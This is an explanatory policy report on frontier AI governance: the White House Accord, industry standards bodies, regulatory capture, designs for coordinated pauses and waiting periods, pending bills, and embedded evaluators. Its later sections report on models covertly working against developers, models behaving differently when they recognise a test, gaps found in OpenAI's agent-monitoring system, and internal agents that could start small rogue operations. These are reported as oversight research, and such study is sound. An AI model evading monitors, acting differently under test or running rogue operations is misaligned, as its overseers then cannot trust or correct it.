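1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways.
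2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. At first the accord had no dates. The administration's AI task force agreed some with the companies on 3 December, and Stan listed them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026):

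| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for building technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt at least basic internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent board committee to check that the company is keeping to the accord |

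These are modest targets. A company can meet the auditing deadline by signing a contract, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing, so all six companies could keep to the timetable and still have no audit results by February. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House describing the minimum standards as "internal standards for internal controls", which would allow each company to set a different standard. The companies only "aim" to hold the board meetings.

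The timing is also awkward, because if the Standards Authority opens early in 2027, the companies will have hired their auditors before the body that is supposed to certify auditors exists. The two efforts could still fit together, since the accord calls for an external auditor and the Authority could define who qualifies.

The accord provides no penalty for a company that misses a deadline or ignores its auditor. It creates no new legal requirements, but leaves room for later laws or regulations. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

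Companies would still have some reasons to comply. An administration that twice held up new models in the summer could create problems for a company that embarrassed the President, although such pressure depends on the President's mood rather than on the danger. A company that falsely told customers or investors it had passed an audit could also be sued under existing laws against deception, but those laws would not stop a company from operating without an auditor if it openly admitted that it had none.

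A government task force monitors the accord, but no government body would monitor the planned Authority. The task force's chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who knows FINRA's system from the supervisor's side because he used to head the SEC. But the task force can only ask the companies about their progress unless a law gives it more power. Amodei told reporters that the accord was "a start".

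### Would the leading companies write rules that suit themselves?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry, or a few companies in it, comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. Critics with very different politics accuse the leading AI developers of seeking this, but their fears are almost opposite.

David Sacks suspects OpenAI and Anthropic of wanting government rules that would benefit them, as the September dare implied. When the same companies signed a voluntary accord, he praised them for "accepting responsibility" for safety. On this view, self-regulation is fine, but laws that leading companies help to write are dangerous.

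Dave Karpf, who teaches political communication at George Washington University, thinks self-regulation is a trap. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he accepts that Amodei's concern about AI is probably sincere but argues that the proposals in the September essay all benefit Anthropic. Requiring every company to adopt the tests and audits that Anthropic already uses would force only its rivals to change. Karpf also expects Anthropic to revise its proposals if they ever get in its way. In February, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, which is some evidence for this, although its stated reason was that rivals would not pause either.

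Amodei compares outside evaluators to bank supervisors. Karpf rejects the comparison, since bank supervisors are there only because the government requires them and can impose large fines. Without government enforcement, Karpf expects outside monitors to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the false accounts of its client Enron.

Pay is one reason outside evaluators may not be independent of AI companies. Karpf notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator with the same skills who earns $80,000 has a strong incentive to apply for a job at the company and to avoid annoying it. If the evaluator earns as much as the company's own staff, the money will probably come from the same investors. The same problem applies to the staff of a standards body, which makes Hassabis's case for industry funding an argument against the plan.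 After Enron, Congress replaced the accounting profession's self-regulation of company audits with a board under the SEC, funded by compulsory fees.

Smaller developers fear that the rules will shut them out. In September, Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He did not object to safety rules as such, but wrote that the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect.

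Rules can favour large companies even if nobody intends it, because much of the cost of certification does not depend on a company's size. If the lawyers, security staff and tests for one model cost $20 million, that is 0.2% of annual spending for a company that spends $10 billion a year, but 20% for a start-up that spends $100 million. Axios also expected start-ups and open-source developers to find certification much harder than OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which already employ the people they would need.

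The first layer of the White House Accord includes monitoring models during deployment. This is a further difficulty for developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. OpenAI can detect misuse of ChatGPT and block users because ChatGPT runs on computers OpenAI controls. A developer that has published its weights cannot see what people do with them or take them back. If this kind of monitoring became a condition for releasing a powerful model, it would in practice ban powerful open-weight models.

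Such a rule would suit companies that sell access to closed models, but that doesn't make it wrong. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, and its developer cannot withdraw it if someone finds that it helps people make a biological weapon. The way to judge whether a rule amounts to capture is to ask whether it would still make sense if the companies proposing it gained nothing. Requiring companies to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons probably would, but requiring them to keep a large compliance department regardless of what the model can do probably would not.

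### Meta, Nvidia and the companies' replies

Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Two weeks later he signed the accord and spoke in favour of its layers of audits and controls, saying the public needed confidence that the technology works as intended (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). The two positions are compatible because Meta chooses its own auditor under the accord, whereas three of its competitors would have designed the standards body. Meta has also published the weights of many of its models, so it has had more to lose than those competitors from rules that favour closed models.

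Nvidia's Huang objected less to the plan than to the warnings behind it. He called it "irresponsible" to make alarming predictions and said the idea of AI destroying humanity "is not grounded on science". Nvidia sells chips to nearly every AI developer, so anything that slows them down or reduces their number threatens its sales. That is a reason to treat Huang's judgement with caution, as well as Amodei's, given Anthropic's market position.

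The developers' main reply to the charge of regulatory capture is that their proposed rules would cover only themselves and a few others. Hassabis, Amodei and Altman all aim their proposals at the small class of models that could cause catastrophic or strategic harm, and none has called for a broad crackdown on AI. This answers part of Gomez's complaint, since most start-ups train nothing near the frontier, but it leaves open who decides where the frontier begins.

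The companies can also point out that all three of them originally wanted federal oversight of the standards body. The government's failure to agree on an executive order is not their fault. Amodei has proposed a federal agency with the power to block releases, which is hard to reconcile with Karpf's claim that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said the purpose of outside testing is to develop standards that can "feed into policy", which would make an industry body a first step towards law.

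This reply addresses the question of motives well. But a temporary arrangement can become permanent if it lets politicians say the problem is solved, and Sacks's response to the accord suggests how that might happen. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. The companies' sincerity would be easier to believe if the Authority's founding rules required it to hand over its powers once a government regulator existed.

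### Supervisors, outside directors and thresholds

Government supervision is the most complete answer to the charge of capture. If an agency had to approve the Authority's rules, as the SEC does FINRA's, Cohere could object to a rule before it took effect and the agency could reject it. A law could also make membership compulsory, which would solve the enforcement problem, but for constitutional reasons compulsory membership should come with government supervision. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling the broker Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought the Constitution probably doesn't allow a private body to put a firm out of business without such a review.

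Government supervision of industry standards needs a willing and competent supervisor. Trump has dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", and an administration that shares this view may supervise very little. Companies can also capture a government agency, especially one that depends on them for expertise. An agency that could approve or block standards for political reasons might do more harm than a private body with narrow powers.

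Outside directors are much easier to arrange, because the companies could give academics, customers, security experts and smaller developers a majority on the Authority's board without asking anyone's permission. FINRA does something similar, with more public than industry members on its board. A majority of outsiders could reject a rule that served only the founders, and might notice problems that insiders take for granted.

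Outsiders could not make Meta join or stop OpenAI from leaving, so including them does nothing for enforcement. If the founders choose every outsider and can decline to renew their terms, the outsiders will also have a reason to avoid displeasing them. The independent committees in the White House Accord offer even less protection against capture, because they consist of the company's own directors, whose duties are largely to the company and its shareholders.

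Safety rules could avoid burdening small companies by applying only to models that reach a dangerous level of capability, for instance in finding and exploiting software flaws. The main problem is that other developers soon catch up. If the threshold were the hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview had in April 2026, the rules would at first cover only a few rich developers. A year or so later, smaller companies and open-weight projects might reach it too, and the rules would then burden them as well.

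The Authority could instead keep raising the threshold so that it always covers only the best few models. Small developers would stay exempt, but a model that was too dangerous to release untested in April could be released untested the following year with the same abilities. A rising threshold makes sense only if society has become better protected, for example because software makers have patched the flaws that such a model could find. Otherwise a fixed threshold is safer, and the fair way to help small developers is to subsidise their tests.

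If the leading companies choose the threshold, they could set it just where their nearest competitors begin. A threshold therefore works better with outsiders on the board, and both work better with a supervisor who can overrule the board. The companies cannot force the administration to supervise them, but they can decide who sits on the Authority's board before it opens. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic keep most of the seats, Gomez's accusation will be hard to rebut.

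## How would a coordinated slowdown work?

An industry body would need more detailed rules for a slowdown than for a safety test. Anthropic said in June that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates" (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Companies would also have to agree on what to limit and what happens to a company that breaks the limit. Public debate has mostly skipped these details. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that when people call for pacing, "no one knows what that means", so supporters can promise benefits that would never arrive and opponents can attack plans that nobody has made.

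### What would companies limit?

A developer trains a model, uses it internally to write code and run experiments, and may then release it to customers. An agreement could restrict any of these stages. At the end of November, Anthropic was restricting all three on its own. According to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), it was delaying pretraining, waiting 14 days before using new models to help build their successors, and pausing the general release of new frontier models until it had better programs for detecting misuse.

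Limits on releases are the easiest to observe, because everyone can see when a model goes on sale. They protect the public from customers who would misuse the model, but they do nothing about a model that its developer keeps for itself. They may even speed up research, since a company that can't sell its best model has more computing power for building the next one.

Limits on training take effect earlier, but researchers can keep improving their methods while a training run is on hold. In a mathematical model built by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, Anthropic's six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland, who works there, thinks this estimate is slightly too low (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). The delay may still have been worthwhile for other reasons. Anthropic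 used the time to move staff to security work and to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

Limits on internal use are meant to curb recursive self-improvement by keeping developers from immediately using a new model to help build a better one. These limits need not delay a release, so customers could in principle use a model before its developer is allowed to use it for research.

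Another option is to limit the computing power that goes into research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies spend no more than 15% of their computing power on making models more capable. In its example, a company that starts at 64% would have to move about half of all its computing power to other uses, such as serving customers or safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) judges caps about as good as delays on internal use, or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. A cap slows research immediately, while a delay has more effect later, when AI does more of the research.

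Companies will be tempted to move work to a stage that the limit doesn't cover. If they agree only to postpone large pretraining runs, they can use the same chips for reinforcement learning on the models they already have. If they cap "capability research", they can relabel some of it as safety research. The distinction is often unclear. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. A company could also do forbidden work on computers that nobody is monitoring. Lifland argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) that such hidden computing would defeat nearly any limit on the inputs to research, including a delay on internal use that doesn't mention computing power.

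### What would trigger the limit?

A cap on computing power can start on an agreed date, regardless of what the next models can do. Other limits start only after a trigger, such as a failed safety test, a serious accident or a sudden acceleration in progress. Waiting for a trigger restricts companies less, because they can work at full speed until there is evidence of danger. But the agreement then depends on choosing the right trigger.

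The simplest mistake in choosing a capability threshold is to set it too high. Suppose that models can do serious damage once they solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks, but companies have agreed to stop at 80%. A model that scores 75% would already be dangerous, but the agreement wouldn't require companies to stop.

Setting the trigger at exactly 60% wouldn't be safe either, because models improve between tests. If they typically gain 20 points from one test to the next, a model that scores 59% and passes may reach 79% before anyone tests it again. The trigger would need to be at about 40%, or companies would need to test more often during training. With a lower trigger, companies would sometimes stop work on a harmless model, so they have a reason to argue for a higher one, especially the company with the best model.

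Test results are also open to dispute. Suppose a test has 100 tasks and the trigger is a score of 50. A model that solves half of all such tasks on average will usually score between 40 and 60, depending on which tasks the test includes. A developer that may repeat the test and choose which result to report will probably be able to report a score below the trigger. The agreement can prevent this by fixing the number of attempts in advance and counting the highest score, since the test is meant to measure what the model can do at its best. Disagreements about the reason for a low score are harder to settle. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right instructions to bring it out.

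Because of this uncertainty, Lifland and Amodei disagree about what to limit. Amodei wants capability thresholds beyond which a company may not train or deploy a model unless its safety and security have improved to match. Lifland would rather cap the computing power used for research. A cap is cruder and slows harmless research as well as dangerous research, but it can take effect without proof that a particular model is dangerous.

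### Who decides, and when can work resume?

Somebody has to rule on disputed results. The developer knows its model best but wants to continue, while its rivals can judge the evidence but gain from its delay. An independent auditor avoids both conflicts of interest, provided that its income doesn't depend on pleasing the companies. Governments have the strongest claim to make decisions that affect the public. OpenAI took this view in June, when it wrote that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must determine the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

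Government decisions can be arbitrary too, as companies discovered when the Trump administration held up their models in the summer. Amodei therefore wants officials to follow a defined procedure when they block a model. Lifland doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of measuring AI risk is so immature. Even so, Lifland would rather let the government block models than leave the decision to companies that weigh the public's risks against their own profits.

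The same decision-maker would probably rule on when work can resume. The pause could end on a fixed date, which is predictable but may arrive before anyone has solved the problem, or when the model meets a safety condition. Meeting that condition may take weeks if a company only has to repair a specific fault. If the company has to prove that a very capable model is safe, nobody may know how to do it, and a pause that companies accepted as temporary could become permanent. They would then have good reason to abandon the agreement or demand an easier condition.

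A compromise would be to set an end date that an independent body can extend. A pause could last 60 days, then continue for 30 days at a time if the model still fails the original test. The pause would end unless the body published its reasons for each extension, and companies could not end it themselves because they had lost patience.

If one company breaks the limit, the others could stop observing it too. That threat may deter cheating, but carrying it out would end the slowdown and leave the public with the race that the agreement was meant to prevent. Making the cheater wait longer than its rivals to resume training would do less damage. For example, a company that secretly trained a model for 30 days during a pause might have to wait 60 days longer than its rivals, so it would lose more time than it gained. Under a private agreement, though, the cheater could refuse to accept the penalty,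 and the others could take it to court only if the agreement was lawful.

### The Alaga–Schuett scheme

Felstead considers a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett the most developed proposal for a coordinated pause. It works as follows:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. Other developers receive notice of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
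4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and find ways to reduce the danger.
5. Work resumes once the models meet defined safety thresholds.

"Failing" here means that a model turns out to be too good at something harmful. Suppose company A's new model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. Company A stops working on it. Companies B and C stop too, because their models are about the same size and were trained by similar methods, so they may well have the same ability or soon acquire it. All three companies continue once they have found safeguards that prevent a model from giving such help and that pass the agreed test.

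The third step makes this a coordinated pause. Without it, A would lose ground to B and C for having tested its model honestly, and each company would have a reason to avoid looking for problems. Because the third step means a failed test sets all the companies back about equally, A loses much less by reporting the result.

Pausing all the companies when one fails a test can create bad incentives. A company that has fallen behind might welcome a failed test, because the pause would stop the leaders as well, so an outside tester should confirm that the failure is real. The company that fails first also has a head start on the repair, and could resume before its rivals if it kept the solution to itself. An agreement could address this by requiring the company to share its safeguards.

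The hardest word to define is "similar". If it covers only models with nearly identical designs, B can keep working by pointing to some technical difference. If it covers every model above a certain size, one strange fault in A's training could halt the whole industry. A better rule might be for B and C to pause while they run the test that A's model failed, and to stay paused only if their own models fail it too.

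Alaga and Schuett describe several versions of the scheme, and Felstead compares three:

| Version | What binds a company | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Nothing except public pressure | Rivals may continue |
| Contract between developers | A promise to the other companies to pause | Greatest risk under competition law |
| Separate contracts with one auditor | A promise to the auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses | Some legal risk, and heavy dependence on the auditor |

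In the voluntary version, each company decides for itself whether to stop after a failed test. OpenAI did roughly this in August and September, but its main competitors did not match its pauses. A contract between developers would solve this problem in theory, since each could enforce the others' commitments. But it would also be a formal agreement among competitors to restrict what they produce, which is why lawyers worry about it most.

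In the auditor-run version, A, B and C each sign a contract with the same organisation and make no direct promises to one another. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend legally, though not safe, because a failure at one company still stops work at another. The auditor can also apply the same test to everyone, and can tell B to stop without giving it the details of A's model. But the auditor would be extremely powerful. A mistaken result could make several companies lose weeks of work, and if the auditor missed a danger, all of them could continue.

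### A waiting period between models

Amodei's November proposal for a "speed limit" would apply to every major new model, whereas the Alaga–Schuett scheme takes effect only when a model fails a test. After training a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would have to wait before using it to improve future frontier models. Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could increase substantially. The delay is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement without banning the many ordinary ways companies already use AI in their research.

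Anthropic's own wait lasts 14 days and applies to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". During the wait, the company will not use the model for research on making later models more capable, but it can use it for safety and security work. Amodei describes the wait as an experiment and says that Anthropic may lengthen it. He recommends a much longer wait for the whole industry than Anthropic will accept while its rivals have none.

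A simple example shows why even a short wait could matter. Suppose the first generation of models takes 120 days to build, and each generation builds the next one 1.5 times faster. The second then takes 80 days, the third about 53, the fourth about 36 and the fifth about 24, for a total of 313 days. If there is a wait of w days after each generation, the time for n generations is

T = 120 × (1 + 2/3 + (2/3)² + … + (2/3)ⁿ⁻¹) + n × w.

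The sum in brackets never exceeds 3, however many generations there are. Without a wait, therefore, even an endless series of generations fits into 360 days. With a wait, the last term keeps growing:

| Wait after each generation | Five generations | Ten generations | Endless generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 313 days | 354 days | 360 days |
| 14 days | 383 days | 494 days | Never finished |
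| 75 days | 688 days | 1,104 days | Never finished |

The 14-day wait makes little difference at first, because it adds only 12% to the 120 days it takes to build the first generation. By the seventh generation, the wait is longer than the build time. A waiting period therefore slows progress most when it would otherwise be fastest, which is when people would have the most trouble keeping up.

Without a wait, the twentieth generation in this example would take 78 minutes. Progress could not keep speeding up by the same factor forever, because training runs and experiments take time however clever the researcher is, so the example is not a forecast.

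The most important simplification is the assumption that all work stops during the wait, when in reality researchers would keep using the previous model. That model needs 120 days to build a generation, so during the 75-day wait after the first generation it would do 62.5% of the work on the second. The new model would then do the remaining 37.5% in 30 days. The second generation would arrive after 105 days, compared with 80 without a wait and 155 if work had stopped, so the wait would delay it by only 25 days.

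More detailed modelling also finds modest delays. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect on the arrival of superintelligence. A 60-day wait postponed it by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because research continued with older models that were only slightly behind. Lifland used the group's model for two earlier milestones:

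| Wait | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians with wide uncertainty, and the two analyses rely on the same model, so they are not independent. Lifland's figures for the longer wait also generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Even so, the delays are far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals, as they stand, would not provide that much time.

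Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much more critical of the 14-day wait. Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's offer to slowing down to 85. Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that dangerous superintelligence is six generations away, in which case the waits would add up to at most 84 days. Lifland is more favourable, partly because the experiment gives Anthropic practice. A company that has never held back a finished model from its own researchers will learn from doing so for two weeks, for example how often the researchers ask for exceptions.

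The wording of a waiting rule matters as much as the length of the wait. If the rule covers only models that are "significantly" better, a company could make many small improvements and never wait. If the threshold is a 10% gain, for example, five successive gains of 5% would make a model 28% better without triggering a wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) avoids this by comparing each new version with the last model that completed its wait, so that small gains add up.

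In annawang's design, the developer starts a waiting period by filing a short digital fingerprint of the model's weights with an auditor. During that period, which might be 10 days at first and later up to 90, the developer can use that version only for safety testing. Any change to the weights would change the fingerprint, so a company could not wait with one version and then use another. The developer could keep training the model during the wait. annawang decided against blocking this because developers would then submit fewer versions for testing, and because the delayed progress might arrive all at once afterwards. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named version, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

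### What would a law add?

The waiting period is one of five principles that Amodei wants Congress to write into law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets them out:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models. The government can block releases, internal use and training if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
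3. Every frontier developer gives embedded evaluators roughly the access that employees have.
4. A speed limit, such as the waiting period, prevents full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry, which is where Amodei's capability thresholds come in.

The list is stronger than Anthropic's recent lobbying would suggest. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and thought it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Lawmakers therefore have some reason to check whether Anthropic supports its chief executive's principles once they are written as precise legal text.

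Congress is considering three main proposals. The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bill by Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, with Democrat Lori Trahan among its cosponsors. That version would have set uniform national rules on audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with stricter requirements for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since revised it. Democratic Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. The third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft by Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy.

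All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They treat pace very differently:

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Effect on pace |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER (revised) | Independent organisations | No direct limit, and no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
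| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside the companies | The government can require limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing models |

MONITOR's licences would slow releases, but a company waiting for approval could keep using its model to build the next one unless the regulator stepped in. SAFE AI comes closest to what Amodei proposes. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, require companies to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues point out that this could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Officials could also use the same powers to require a waiting period or cap computing power, so the draft leaves much of the choice between the designs above to them.

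The main advantage of a law over an agreement between companies is that no company can decline to join. Amodei wrote that a single company's defection would be enough to endanger the public, even if Anthropic and most others behave perfectly. A law could bind Meta and SpaceXAI on the same day as OpenAI, require companies to admit inspectors, and punish violations with fines or orders to stop. Felstead argues that it would also largely remove the problem with competition law, because companies that stop work when a statute requires it are not conspiring.

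A law also changes who sets the limit. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other non-profits, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, urged the Senate to have the government set binding standards. They wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". This is true of Anthropic's 14 days, which the company chose and can shorten at any time.

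Legislation can make matters worse if it replaces stronger rules. Amodei wants a federal law mainly to set minimum standards, with states free to go further in most areas. None of the three current proposals would override stricter state laws. Amodei also thinks a company that obeys the law should still have to pay for harm it causes through carelessness. Otherwise, a company could comply with an outdated test, ignore a danger the test didn't cover, and use its certificate of compliance as a defence in court. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei on both state laws and liability.

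A federal law would also be slow to arrive. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation that the new Democratic Congress passes. Under SAFE AI, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the act in early 2027, its limits on pace would probably start in the second half of 2028. In the example above, the fifth generation is ready in just over ten months if there is no wait.

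## How could each company know that the others were complying?

Whether a limit on AI development comes from a law or a contract, each company needs some reason to believe its rivals are complying. Promises are not enough, because a company could take the lead by hiding a training run. A company's use of chips and electricity reveals little about whether it is training a model, because it can use the same resources to answer customers' questions one week and train a new model the next. Anthropic therefore wants systems that let developers verify that others around the world have stopped or slowed down, and that nobody is using the slowdown as cover to get ahead.

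### Catching a breach is easier than proving compliance

In its June essay, Anthropic called detectability "a lower standard than verifiability" and argued that even detection is much harder for AI than for other technologies. A breach is detectable if others would probably notice it, while compliance is verifiable if a company can show that it is keeping the agreement. Verification is harder because even ten searches that find nothing could have missed an undeclared training run somewhere else, whereas finding one such run is enough to prove a breach.

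Inspections can at least make cheating look unlikely. Suppose company B thinks there is a 10% chance that company A is cheating, and relies on an inspector who catches half of all cheats and never accuses an honest company. If the inspector finds nothing, the chance falls to

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) = 5.3%.

If one company in ten is cheating, a company cleared by an inspector who catches nine cheats in ten still has a 1.1% chance of being a cheat. But real inspectors also accuse honest companies. If this inspector wrongly accuses one honest company in 20, a third of all accusations will be false. An agreement therefore needs a way to check an accusation before the other companies respond by racing.

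### What embedded evaluators need

Amodei calls embedded evaluators "the key step for *verifiability*" of any promise to slow down. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the finished model, so they would have been too late to catch the Hugging Face break-in. Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, gives two more reasons for earlier access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Safety also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

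The finished model is even less useful for checking a slowdown, because examining it reveals little about how much computing power went into it or whether the developer is already using it to build the next one. To find out, someone has to see the company's records and talk to its staff.

On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have:

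- the same access as a company's own highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff;
- control over what they write, with temporary redactions only for critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property;
- a direct line to the company's board;
- no other significant business with the company, and no payment that depends on what they find;
- protection against lawsuits and loss of funding if their findings are unflattering.

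On the day of the letter, Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic pays for the evaluations directly, although it said that pooled or government money would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which seems hard to reconcile with the Forum's condition about other business.

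This doesn't mean Accenture will be lenient. Even if all of Anthropic's first billion went to Accenture, that would be about $200 million a year, well under 1% of the firm's revenue. Accenture could afford to lose the contract, while a small non-profit might have to close if it lost its one large client. But OpenAI would have to decide whether to hold back its own models based on Accenture's report, and might reasonably prefer an evaluator that Anthropic doesn't pay.

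Access and independence are also of little use without a definite claim to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies don't yet make standard claims about safety that an outsider could confirm or refute. Some limits on pace are easier to check than safety. For example, an evaluator could confirm that a company waited 14 days before using a model for research, or spent no more than 15% of its computing power on improving capabilities, provided everyone agrees on what counts.

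### What the companies have put in place

Anthropic has gone furthest, announcing on 15 October that it was giving a team from METR employee-like access (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team has six members and can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can still require the team to redact some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

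The first results came three weeks later. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This partial disagreement with its host is modest evidence of METR's independence. Anthropic heavily redacted the separate assessment of its research speed, but METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

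OpenAI followed in November. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but the programme that the company announced on 16 November is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, which have different tasks:

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
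| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves which Transluce staff may take part and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, and can report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will also give its full findings, including unpublished results on internal models, to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

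The rules on conversations are the most restrictive. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo may not publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, and none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

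Even limited access can reveal important gaps in monitoring. Before the November programme, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reported that reinforcement learning runs had no such monitoring when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors all of those runs for its most capable models.

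The other frontier developers have done less. The heads of Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Microsoft also called for outside evaluation in September. Google and Meta, like Anthropic and OpenAI, had given METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report concluded that the companies' internal AI agents could plausibly start small rogue operations but not robust ones. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI had apparently not admitted resident evaluators by early December, although the White House Accord commits all three parent companies to outside auditors.

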